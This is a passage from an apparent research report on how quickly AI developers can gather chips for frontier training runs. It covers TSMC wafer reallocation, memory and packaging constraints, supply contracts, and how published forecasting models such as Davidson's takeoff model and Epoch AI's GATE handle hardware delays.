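These results roughly match the range of 0.55% to 3% from OpenAI's budget, though Behemoth is slightly below it as a share of all chips sold and Grok 4 is slightly above it as a share of working chips. Behemoth used about 13% of the computing power that Meta's AI researchers had at the end of 2024. Grok 4 must have used nearly all of xAI's, since the company had about 200,000 H100 equivalents in total at that point. A young company with few users can do that, but OpenAI would have to switch off products that serve around a billion people.

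None of these runs is from 2026. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year, a run one year after Grok 4 would need about 1.1 million H100 equivalents for three months, or 3.5% of the extrapolated stock in mid-2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 site had about that many by then, although the company may have rented out some of them.

A training run at a single site can use no more chips than the largest site holds. According to Epoch AI, Colossus was the largest site when it opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s and again in February 2025 with 200,000, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic passed it that June with 300,000. Each time, the largest site held between 2% and 3% of the chips sold worldwide by that date. Colossus 2 is at about 3.5%, which suggests the share is rising slowly. This would be expected if the size of the largest site doubles every seven months and the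 world's stock of chips doubles every nine.

### What counts as one run

A developer may train a model on only part of a cluster, so cluster size can overstate the number of chips used in a run. By late 2024 Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier training, but it used 32,000 to train Behemoth. Estimating the run's share of the chip stock from the whole cluster would give about three times the actual figure.

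Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference harder to draw. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a grading system scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is a form of inference. It keeps chips less busy than ordinary training does, so the same number of operations takes more hardware. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in the main training phase and at most 20% in reinforcement learning.

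The effect on the estimate for Grok 4 could be large. If half of its operations were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak speed, the run would have needed about 430,000 chips for three months, or 200,000 for more than six months. Its share of the chip stock could be twice as high with the same number of operations.

Compute for reinforcement learning also grew very quickly at first. According to Epoch AI, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain this growth rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their hardware. An estimate of the share of the chip stock based on 2024 spending may therefore be too low for later models.

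The share of chips a run can use also depends on whether it can be spread across sites. Chips that update a model together need fast connections, but those that generate attempts for reinforcement learning mainly need an up-to-date copy of the model, so a developer can place them elsewhere. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 470,000 H100 equivalents at New Carlisle and probably most of another 200,000 at an Amazon site in Mississippi. A run that filled New Carlisle would have used 2.9% of the world's working chips, assuming a total of 16 million H100 equivalents, and a run that filled both sites would have used 4.2%.

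It is also unclear when a run ends. A developer may train one large base model and then release several improved versions over the following year, each after more reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu count the base model's computation only once in such cases. A forecaster could treat each version as a new run that needs chips, or all of them as one continuous run. If they are one run, the developer doesn't have to gather all its chips before a particular date, and accumulation time becomes a less meaningful measure.

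### What the formula gives

For a single run, then, the stock share is probably between 0.5% and 3.5%. How far its output share can rise above that depends partly on the company's purchases and partly on how it uses what it buys. If a company's share of new chips equals its share of existing ones, that share cancels out of the ratio:

a/s = fraction of the company's new chips given to the run ÷ fraction of its existing chips used by the run

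A company that uses 10% of its chips for its largest run could therefore raise the ratio to five by giving the next run half of its new chips, or to ten by giving it all of them, without having to outbid anyone. The next table uses the formula to give times in months for these cases, and for a company that doesn't change how it divides its chips internally but buys new ones as aggressively as Anthropic seems to have done in 2025.

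| Case | a/s | D = 7.5 | D = 9 | D = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Buys like Anthropic in 2025 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Half of new chips to the run, up from 10% | 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| All new chips to the run, up from 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The choice of doubling time changes each result by less than 25% of its central value. The ratio has a much larger effect, and a developer can change it far more through internal decisions than any of the five developers did through purchases in 2025. The row for half of new chips shows roughly what a company like OpenAI could manage if inference kept receiving the other half and experiments received no new chips.

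Growth from outside purchases is also temporary. In Epoch AI's scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20% of the world's computing power to about 80% within five years. A company with 80% of the stock cannot receive more than 100% of new output, so the ratio of its share of new output to its share of the stock can't exceed 1.25.

All these times are for a run of the present size and are counted from when the new chips ship in volume, about a year after tape-out in Rubin's case. If the next run needs five times the computing power, making its chips would take nine months instead of 2.4 with five times the present share of production, and 23 months with the present share.

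Uncertainty about the size of a run also makes the wait uncertain. A developer that receives 11% of the world's new chips and gives half of them to the run has an output share of 5.5%. With a nine-month doubling time, it would wait just over one month if the run needs 0.5% of the world's computing power, and more than six months if it needs 3.5%.

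## How chip capacity has been reallocated in practice

Since 2025, TSMC and the memory makers have moved capacity from phones and PCs to AI chips, which has raised the number of AI chips for all buyers. When the same production line can make both products, such a move takes two or three quarters to yield extra chips. A frontier training run could in theory shorten its wait considerably by taking a larger share of new chips, but there is no clear public example of a chipmaker reserving new chips for one.

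### Wafers that used to go to phones

Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which at first was used mainly for phone and PC chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include the central processors and networking chips in the same racks as the AI chips.

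Raising AI's share from 60% to 86% would give it about 45% more wafers even if total output stayed the same. That is a large gain for one year, but it can't be repeated, because going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%. Some of the gain would come from wafers that phone makers were giving up anyway, since they were already planning to move to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process.

Chiam and colleagues also calculated what would happen if phone sales fell and TSMC gave the freed wafers to AI chips. They expected phone makers to use 437,000 wafers at 3 nanometres in 2026. They estimated that a quarter of these, about 109,000 wafers, could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Moving 5% would make roughly 100,000 Rubins or 300,000 TPUs. According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026), TSMC could process 160,000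 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter, so a quarter of the phone wafers is about 20 days of production.

The estimate of 700,000 Rubins implies only 6.4 per wafer. Each Rubin has two large dies, so a wafer would supply 25 Rubins at the 50 good dies per wafer assumed earlier for Blackwell. The same wafers would then make 2.7 million, so 700,000 looks like a cautious estimate. Supporting chips probably explain part of the gap, because the central processor and network switches in a Rubin rack also need 3-nanometre wafers. Poor yields early in production would explain more of it.

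Dean projects that a Rubin performs like about six H100s, so 700,000 more Rubins would add 4.2 million H100 equivalents. By the extrapolation used earlier, the industry sold about 23 million H100 equivalents in the year to September 2026, so output would rise by about 18%. If a frontier run's share of output stayed the same, this would cut its accumulation time from nine months to about eight. Doubling the run's share of existing output instead would cut the time to 5.3 months.

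The industry had more spare capacity when Davidson and colleagues made their estimate. TSMC was using only about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. By late 2025 it was using near or above 100%, partly by postponing maintenance. A large order placed in early 2025 could have used idle machines, but a year later it would have taken wafers from another customer. Fuller lines also tend to have longer queues, which lengthen the pipeline time.

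It is unclear how many wafers TSMC has moved away from phone chips. Its smartphone revenue rose 10% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose 22%. These figures come from 张's transcript of the company's October earnings call, in *台积电法说会*. Phone revenue could have risen even if TSMC made fewer 3-nanometre wafers for phones, because new phones go on sale in autumn and the 2-nanometre process costs more.

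### Memory and packaging have to move too

Every additional Rubin also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that memory makers began producing in volume in 2026.

HBM needs more wafer capacity per bit than other DRAM, which greatly reduces what AI chips can gain from weak sales of consumer devices. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in device shipments would free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of the year's total demand for HBM. But the wafers used to make that DRAM would yield only about 27% of the year's HBM demand if HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and 20% if it needs four times as much. Their main forecast was a fall of 10% to 15%. A 10%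 fall would free enough wafers for 8% to 11% of the year's HBM demand, and they thought memory makers had already allowed for a fall of that size in their plans.

Memory makers also have less reason to switch production to HBM than they used to. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its profit margins have reached or passed those on HBM sold under existing contracts. AI chip companies would probably have to offer more for HBM in the next price negotiations, which cover 2027. These companies need ordinary DRAM as well, since each central processor in a Rubin rack comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation.

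Consumers have paid for part of this shift. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and that industry analysts expected the PC market to shrink by 11% and the phone market by 13% in 2026.

Packaging has held up output before. In 2023 weak demand for phones and PCs left TSMC's 5-nanometre lines less than 70% full, so Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it needed them. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints*, TSMC would have to store these wafers until companies further down the supply chain could package them. Nvidia got a somewhat better price but did not get finished chips any sooner.

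By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described packaging as "tight but easing", partly because Nvidia and others could send work to outside companies such as Amkor. But in October TSMC was reportedly considering raising its CoWoS prices by up to 20%. Tom's Hardware put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cited figures from Taiwan's China Times of more than 130,000 and more than 200,000. Capacity would more than double on the first pair of figures but grow by only about half on the second, and that difference could determine whether packaging limits output again in 2027.

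### Refusals, premiums and long contracts

In January 2026 The Information reported that TSMC had told Nvidia and Broadcom it could not give them as much capacity as they wanted. Broadcom, which orders Google's TPUs from TSMC, had asked repeatedly. At a ceremony in Arizona that September, TSMC's C. C. Wei joked to customers, "I don’t have any more wafers to share with you", according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. According to the Taiwanese news report *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, recalled that when he asked Wei for more capacity as a friend, Wei replied that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were his friends too and asked what he would do about them.

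Wei says TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers", according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, but others disagree. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" that gave AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. Wccftech's *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained*, citing the trade newspaper DigiTimes, reports that long-standing customers come first. CNAS adds that TSMC reserves capacity for reliable buyers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand collapses.

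These accounts are consistent if TSMC mainly protects established customers and trusts some forecasts more than others. According to Maruccia in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, TSMC traditionally allocates production based on customers' annual forecasts. It also fears being left with idle lines, as it was after the pandemic. This system is least suited to customers such as a developer that suddenly needs ten times its usual share.

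TSMC's allotments to its customers change. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had received more 3-nanometre capacity after Amazon expanded its tape-outs of AI chips, although Nvidia and Apple still dominated. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS packaging in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). Because total capacity is growing, Nvidia could still get more packages than before with a smaller share.

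Paying more secures only a little extra capacity. TSMC is reportedly considering price increases of 5% to 10% for advanced wafers in 2027, and premiums for capacity beyond a customer's allotment could push some costs up by as much as 25%. Nvidia could easily afford that. Its gross margin is about 75%, so its cost of goods sold is about 25 cents per dollar of sales, and even a 25% rise in all of it would take only about six cents. Yet TSMC turned Nvidia down, so price cannot have been the only obstacle. The premium buys capacity only when there is some to spare, and CNAS says that long-term contracts can make additional capacity unavailable at any price.

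Nvidia has reserved supplies years ahead. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, with the latest increase mostly for memory. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule for these commitments.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Commitments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion |
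| Fiscal 2028 | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $26 billion |

The figure for fiscal 2028 is about as much as Nvidia should need for the whole year. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 is on course to be somewhat over $400 billion, and it expects 75% growth and a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, which implies costs of around $200 billion that year. This comparison is rough because some of the parts will go into chips sold later, but it suggests that Nvidia had already reserved most of its supplies for 2027 by the autumn of 2026. Much more of its supply for fiscal 2029 is still unreserved.

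Broadcom has done the same, securing wafers, memory and substrates through 2028, according to BTW Media's *Broadcom and TSMC flag AI chip supply pressure*. TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026) reported that a Broadcom manager said in March that TSMC was nearing its production limits. The shortage is therefore worst for companies without such contracts. A developer that wants many more chips in 2027 will mostly have to get them from Nvidia, Broadcom or another company that has already reserved the capacity.

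Those companies have promised many of their chips to others. Amazon is taking two million more Nvidia GPUs between the third quarter of fiscal 2027 and the second quarter of fiscal 2029, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Manufacturing Dive reports that Nvidia expects demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028.

### How many quarters a shift takes

Chiam and colleagues wrote that TSMC was starting wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 in early 2026 for a large increase in output in the second half of the year. That gap of about two quarters gives a rough idea of how soon new wafer starts lead to more chips.

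The other example began in March, when uncertainty over US export rules stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. CNAS reports that Nvidia redirected TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin, for which it had confirmed orders from OpenAI, Google and other American companies. The two chips use different processes, so Nvidia couldn't exchange H200 wafers for Rubin wafers one for one, and some of the benefit to Rubin may have come from freed memory and packaging capacity. A Rubin wafer started in March would have become finished chips around September, again about two quarters later.

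Combining these examples with the factory times given earlier produces the following estimates.

| Change | Who has to agree | Time until extra chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gives more of its own new chips to training | The developer's leadership | Almost none |
| A seller sends finished chips to a different buyer | The seller, and usually the buyer that loses them | Weeks |
| TSMC starts AI wafers instead of phone wafers on the same process | TSMC, the phone company if it has a contract, and suppliers of memory and packaging | 2–3 quarters |
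| TSMC converts 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work | TSMC, its equipment suppliers and customers for 5-nanometre chips | Up to 5 quarters or more |
| TSMC builds another factory | TSMC, with customers' commitments | Several years |

The third row includes two quarters for wafers and packaging and up to one for negotiation. The delay could be longer if TSMC waited for the next round of annual forecasts. The estimate for conversions is based on TSMC needing some new machines, which can take eight months to arrive. The first wafers then need about six months to become chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex*, TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan throughout 2026. Conversions that reuse existing machines should be quicker.

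Equipment may become harder to get. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much as it had originally planned, and it has reportedly stopped bargaining for discounts on this year's orders so that the machines arrive on time.

A developer that needs more wafers therefore has to ask for them well before the chips come out. Suppose it asks for five times its usual share on the day volume shipments begin, and the extra wafers take six months to become chips. In those six months, its usual share supplies 59% of the chips it needs. The larger share supplies the rest in about three weeks, for a total wait of 6.7 months. The wait would have been 2.4 months if the developer had arranged the larger share six months earlier, and nine months with no increase.

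TSMC has said that it now plans with major customers at least two to three years in advance, according to a transcript on SemiWiki.

### More AI chips, but not specifically for training

TSMC's shift towards AI, such as starting GPU wafers in place of phone wafers, affects every kind of AI work because TSMC doesn't decide whether the chips will train models or answer users' questions.

The 700,000 extra Rubins would supply nearly four times the 1.1 million H100 equivalents that a frontier run in mid-2026 might need. If the run received only 3.5% of those chips, it would get about 147,000 H100 equivalents, or 13% of what it needs.

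Some agreements steer chips towards particular developers. The H200 case is the clearest in 2026, because Nvidia moved capacity to a design that OpenAI and Google had ordered. Google's TPU production has also grown, partly to serve Anthropic. Nvidia also helps provide buildings for OpenAI. It has secured 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI at SoftBank Energy's Portsmouth campus, according to SiliconANGLE. Nvidia's November results included $105 billion in credit support for an Ohio campus, apparently the same project, which will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases.

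None of these agreements reserves the chips for training, so the developer still decides how to use them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's "most intense internal conversations" were about how to allocate computing power. Developers' allocation decisions may affect frontier training more than TSMC's decisions do, but they are rarely public.

### What governments can do

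Export rules give the US government some influence over who gets chips. A company that wants to sell H200s to China has to certify that the shipments won't divert capacity from the US market. CNAS doubts that anyone can credibly promise this, since nearly all AI chips draw on the same limited supplies. Even so, uncertainty about the rules led Nvidia to change its production plans in March, though it was shipping Hopper chips to China again by the autumn.

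Export rules can keep chips away from a buyer, but they don't send them to a training run. The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further, letting the US president require companies to fill orders needed for national defence before others. But TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, outside the law's direct reach. The law does reach TSMC's Arizona factories, but all the company's advanced packaging is still in Asia, so a priority order for Arizona wafers wouldn't be enough to produce finished AI chips. The government would probably have more success with Nvidia, an American company that already controls a large share of the output.

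The government is a tiny buyer compared with the largest cloud companies. Congress approved $30 million for fiscal 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. The cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion that year, roughly 23,000 times as much.

### What a larger share costs

A developer that gives more chips to a frontier run has fewer for its users and for experiments. CNAS lists the developer's options as stricter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models and a worse product. Anthropic tightened its peak-hour usage limits in March 2026. In November 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said a lack of computing power was already forcing the company to limit usage and hold back new features and models.

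Suppose a developer uses 10% of its chips for its largest run, 40% to serve users and 50% for experiments and other work. To repeat the run on new chips, it gives the run half of its new chips instead of 10%. If its total number of chips doubles every nine months, the run has enough after 2.4 months, when the total has grown by 20%. By then the run has received chips equal to 10% of the original stock, instead of the 2% it would have received at its usual share. The difference, 8% of the original stock, would otherwise have gone to serving users, experiments and other work.

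If the difference comes entirely from serving users, that work gets no new chips during those 2.4 months and ends up with a sixth less capacity than it would have had. A company with annualized revenue of $30 billion, as Anthropic had in April 2026, would lose about $1.25 billion if its revenue fell by a sixth during a three-month run. If the difference comes from experiments instead, they end up with about 13% less capacity.

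The revenue figure is probably too high, because a sensible company would first cut its least profitable uses, such as free accounts. Jensen Huang suggested the opposite in February 2026, when he said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues would quadruple if they had twice as much computing power. But his company, Nvidia, sells the chips and benefits from such claims, and revenue can't keep growing with the square of computing power once the most eager customers have enough.

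Running fewer experiments could be the more serious loss, because developers use them to find better algorithms. Taking chips from experiments to speed up a training run would slow the software loop, which Davidson and colleagues expect to run ahead of the others.

Still, a developer trying to reach the frontier might well pay $1.25 billion to start a run more than six months sooner if it had no other way to start. Usually, though, it can train on chips it already owns, which may be why there are no clear cases of companies reserving most of a new design for one run.

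Getting the extra chips from outside the company is harder. The seller has to disappoint another buyer, often one that places large orders every year and possibly a cloud company with its own AI models. The developer would have to offer enough to compensate both the seller and that buyer.

### Are chips really what is missing?

All of this assumes that a run is waiting for chips. If the building or its power supply is the last thing to be ready, then

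wait for the run = the longer of the wait for chips and the wait for the site

In the earlier example, giving the run five times the usual share of production cuts the wait for chips from nine months to 2.4. If the site is ready six months after volume shipments begin, the run can start then, so the larger share saves three months instead of 6.6. If the site takes nine months or more, the larger share saves no time, and the chips sit in storage until the site is ready.

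CNAS argues that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chips became the tightest one in 2026 and would probably remain so for at least another year. It quotes Altman, who said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" but was chips at the time, and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who named memory as the bottleneck in March. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Wei said in January that cloud companies had told him they began working on their power supply five or six years earlier and now needed chips.

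Some of this evidence could reflect a shortage of either chips or power. Google's Sundar Pichai said only that his company was "supply constrained", which could mean either. CNAS also points out that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, but a rented H100 is already installed and has electricity, so its price would rise in either case. TSMC's refusals and Nvidia's very large purchase commitments are better evidence of a chip shortage, because companies that lacked the power to install more chips would have less reason to compete for wafers.

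Other evidence suggests that power and data centre sites are also in short supply. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. Huang said in August 2026 that land, power and buildings were "often two to three years out", and Nvidia's support for a campus with $105 billion in guarantees also suggests that sites are hard to find. TSMC has sent its own teams to check construction and power at US data centres. In October 张 quoted Wei as saying that the feedback was good, though TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about its expansion.

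Power and chip shortages also affect each other. A company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. When its power supply improves, it may have too few chips. Companies can also name different bottlenecks at the same time because, according to CNAS, each company's tightest constraint depends on its existing contracts, supply agreements and investment plans.

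Across the industry, the evidence suggests that chips, rather than power or data centres, are the main constraint in 2026. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that new chips waited about two to three months for installation at the end of 2025, since a severe power shortage would have left many more of them idle. But a single frontier run may need one of the largest sites in the world, which can easily be late even when the average data centre is ready. A developer should therefore check that its site will be ready before it pays for a larger share of chips.

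When power is short, a developer can still use new chips by installing them in place of older ones. If the new chips do more computation per watt, the same site can support a larger run. Nvidia expects the Portsmouth campus to go through several such upgrades over 20 years. In an existing building with suitable cooling, the chips could again be the last thing to arrive, and a larger share of chip production would still shorten the wait.

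## What forecasting models assume about chip delays

Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to assume how long new chips take to arrive and how many go to training. Published models differ widely on both. One way to compare them is to work out what happens in each if frontier training's share of chips rises tenfold.

Most of these models use the stock share, while reallocation raises the output share. The stock share follows slowly, because it still includes all the chips made before the change. If frontier runs start to receive ten times their original share of new chips, then after t months

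stock share ÷ original stock share = 10 − 9/2^(t/D)

If the chip stock doubles every nine months, the stock share is 5.5 times its original level after nine months and 7.75 times after 18. It approaches ten times the original level but never reaches it. To raise the share faster, developers have to move existing chips from other work.

### A fixed delay of one year

Less than two years before he co-wrote footnote 9, Tom Davidson built a simulation of AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He calls this period the takeoff. Its length depends on how quickly the effective compute of the largest training run grows:

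effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the run

The dollars spent on the run are the world's spending on AI computation multiplied by the largest run's share of it.

In this model, a hardware improvement reaches new chips one year after researchers develop it. This delay is an average over improvements that need a new factory and improvements that don't. The model has no separate setting for the production ramp, but it distinguishes the stock of AI chips from annual production, so better chips still take months or years to become a large part of the world's computing power.

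An average delay of one year is probably a little short. With six months for a new design and three years for a new factory, the average is one year only if a fifth of improvements need a factory. But Rubin took about a year without needing a new factory. If most launches take as long as Rubin's, any improvement that needs a factory pushes the average above a year.

The exact length of the hardware delay has little effect on the results. Davidson varied each setting between a conservative and an aggressive value, and the delay isn't among the seven settings he lists as most important for the speed of takeoff. Better hardware initially accounts for about a seventh of the growth in the largest training run. The rest comes from better software, more spending and a larger share of the world's chips.

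Davidson's model assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. The largest run's share then grows every year until it reaches a cap of about 10%. He gives the growth as about threefold a year but also as 72%, which is only about twofold under his definition of growth rates. The twofold rate fits his other figures. The largest run's effective compute grows about fivefold a year while the share is rising and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, so the share contributes a factor of two. At that rate, a tenfold rise in the share takes about three years.

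How much a larger share for training runs shortens takeoff depends on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much. In a simplified version of his model that leaves out AI's own contribution to research, effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take ten years to increase that much. A tenfold rise in the share would cut this to about seven and a half years. If full automation needs only 100 times as much, the same rise would shorten takeoff from five years to between two and three. In the full model, where AI speeds up research, the median takeoff over 10,000 simulations lasts about three years.

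In an accompanying post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson writes that using a larger fraction of the world's chips "plays a central role" in takeoffs that last less than a year. He adds that much recent progress also came from using a larger fraction of chips, which "can only go on for so long".

Developers seem to have used up that source faster than he expected. In 2023 he thought the largest run's share could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, and that 10- to 100-fold growth would still be possible in 2030. If a single run uses 0.5% to 3.5% of the chip stock, as estimated earlier, its share can rise only 3- to 20-fold before reaching the 10% cap. The comparison is rough, because a run that occupies 2% of all chips for three months uses only 0.5% of the year's computation. Measured against a full year's computation, the share could rise 12- to 80-fold,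 which is still within the range he expected for 2030.

He also expected chip production to grow much more slowly. In his model, world spending on AI computation doubles every three years after the wake-up, whereas Nvidia's data-centre revenue has recently doubled in about 11 months. A larger share of output saves more time when production grows slowly. If spending and computation per dollar each double every three years, computing power doubles every 18 months. By the formula for the accumulation time, increasing the share tenfold then saves more than 15 months, compared with less than eight months at the recent doubling time of nine months.

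### Delays that grow with the size of the order

A fixed delay can't be right for orders of every size. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treat the size of the order as the main issue. They write that manufacturing will be easy if AI needs about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it needs about a billion. They estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they get by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps. One step is a massive increase in the production of chips and power, which they consider 46% likely if the other technical steps succeed.

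In spring 2026, TSMC had the capacity to make about two million 3-nanometre wafers a year. Using all of that capacity, 100,000 wafers would take less than three weeks and a billion would take about 500 years. A larger share matters most between these extremes. At constant output, a customer with 5% of the capacity would wait ten years for a million wafers, while a customer with 50% would wait one year.

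Giving training a larger share of chips would do little to change this forecast, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI to be in use throughout the economy, so most of the chips have to run finished models. Giving ten times as many chips to training would leave fewer for that.

Chips are also not the main reason their forecast is so low. If the increase in chip production were certain, the forecast would rise only from 0.4% to about 0.9%. In estimating that increase, they are more uncertain about how much computing power AI will need and how far AI will speed up the work than about how many years construction takes.

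The table gives estimates from a 2025 Epoch AI essay of how long it takes to overcome the main obstacle at each level of investment by a single developer. The essay uses "lead time" for the whole period from planning a new AI model to releasing it, which is broader than the meaning used in this report.

| Main obstacle | Developer's investment in computing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
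| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The two years for a factory upgrade include 12 to 18 months to receive equipment, most of it from ASML, plus time to install it and reach a high yield. Each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year. However, a later passage in the essay gives eight months as the main estimate for the same increase and four as plausible.

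Epoch AI expects these delays to add up because investors will expand in steps, waiting for the results of each before paying for the next. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer delays, Epoch AI's best guess is 2035.

The expected slowdown had not reached OpenAI by 2026. By later estimates, its computing power grew 3.2- to 4.6-fold in 2025, and it planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. But the essay predicts that delays will lengthen over several years, and there are signs of that. OpenAI's planned spending of $50 billion for 2026 falls between the last two rows of the table, where the delay is at least two years. TSMC now plans with its major customers at least two to three years ahead.

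### Can developers keep shifting their own chips?

According to Epoch AI's essay, even if a developer's total computing power grows more slowly, the developer could keep raising training computation fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of its chips for training.

If total computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, training's share of it has to grow about 2.3-fold a year for training compute to grow about 5-fold. OpenAI's largest run may use about 20% of the company's chips. At that rate, its share would have to reach about 45% after one year and slightly more than 100% after two.

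In practice, OpenAI probably didn't need to shift so many chips to training. If its total computing power grew 4.6-fold in 2025, training's share would have had to rise by only 9% to sustain a fivefold increase in training compute. If the total grew 3.2-fold, the share would have had to rise by 56%.

The available figures don't show such a shift either. OpenAI gave research a smaller share of its chips in 2025 than in 2024. It may have used more of those chips for final training runs, proportionally, but Denain and Wu's breakdown covers only 2024. The large runs used earlier to check the stock share also date from 2025 or before, so it is uncertain whether training computation kept growing fivefold into 2026.

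A developer whose largest run uses 5% of its computing power over the year could make its next run ten times larger by giving it half of the total. Reaching the same size through growth in total computing power alone would take nearly three years at 2.2-fold a year, or about a year and a half at 4.6-fold, though the developer can save that time only once.

### A higher price instead of a delay

Epoch AI has also built a model with no waiting period for chips. *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy under an imaginary planner who decides each year how much to spend on consumption, computing hardware, other equipment and research. The planner gets hardware in the year it is bought but pays much more for it when the stock grows quickly.

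Two settings determine the extra cost of growing the stock faster. The first is an adjustment timescale of two years, which comes from a study of 635 factory projects in which construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. At that timescale, the extra cost becomes significant once the stock grows by about 50% a year (one divided by two years). The second is a cost exponent of 4, which determines how steeply the cost climbs as growth speeds up. For ordinary equipment, *GATE* uses a timescale of one year and an exponent of 2.

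If g is the fraction of the existing stock that the planner adds in a year, *GATE*'s equation gives

average price ÷ ordinary price = ((1 + 2g)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8g

Suppose that all the world's AI hardware would cost $1 trillion at ordinary prices. Doubling it in one year means g is 1 and the price is ten times the ordinary one, so the new hardware would cost $10 trillion. If the planner spent only $1 trillion, the stock would grow by 37%.

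The exponent is largely a judgement about how hard the supply chain is to expand. *GATE* suggests a range of 3 to 5. Doubling the stock in a year would cost about four times the ordinary price with an exponent of 3, and about 24 times with an exponent of 5. The paper's example of these costs appears to contain a mistake. It says that with a one-year timescale and an exponent of 2, spending as much as the existing stock is worth would waste about 70% of the money. The equation gives a loss of 27%, so the 70% seems to be the share that isn't wasted.

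*GATE*'s default settings seem to make prices rise too steeply to fit the recent expansion. The world's AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth was steady through the year, the equation implies a price about nine times the ordinary one. Cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion in 2026, and chipmakers sold roughly 23 million H100 equivalents in the year to September. Dividing the investment by the sales gives about $30,000 per H100 equivalent, including buildings and power. *GATE* gives the same figure as the price of an H100 alone.

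This check is rough because the two periods overlap only partly, some of the spending had nothing to do with AI, and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. But these problems are unlikely to hide a ninefold increase. A better explanation is that TSMC could move existing capacity from phones to AI chips without building a factory for every expansion. Once that capacity runs out, cost increases might be closer to what *GATE* predicts.

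Better chip designs also spread gradually in *GATE*, because they improve only newly bought hardware, while old hardware wears out at about 30% a year. But the model runs in one-year steps, so it can't show the difference between a six-month and a nine-month wait.

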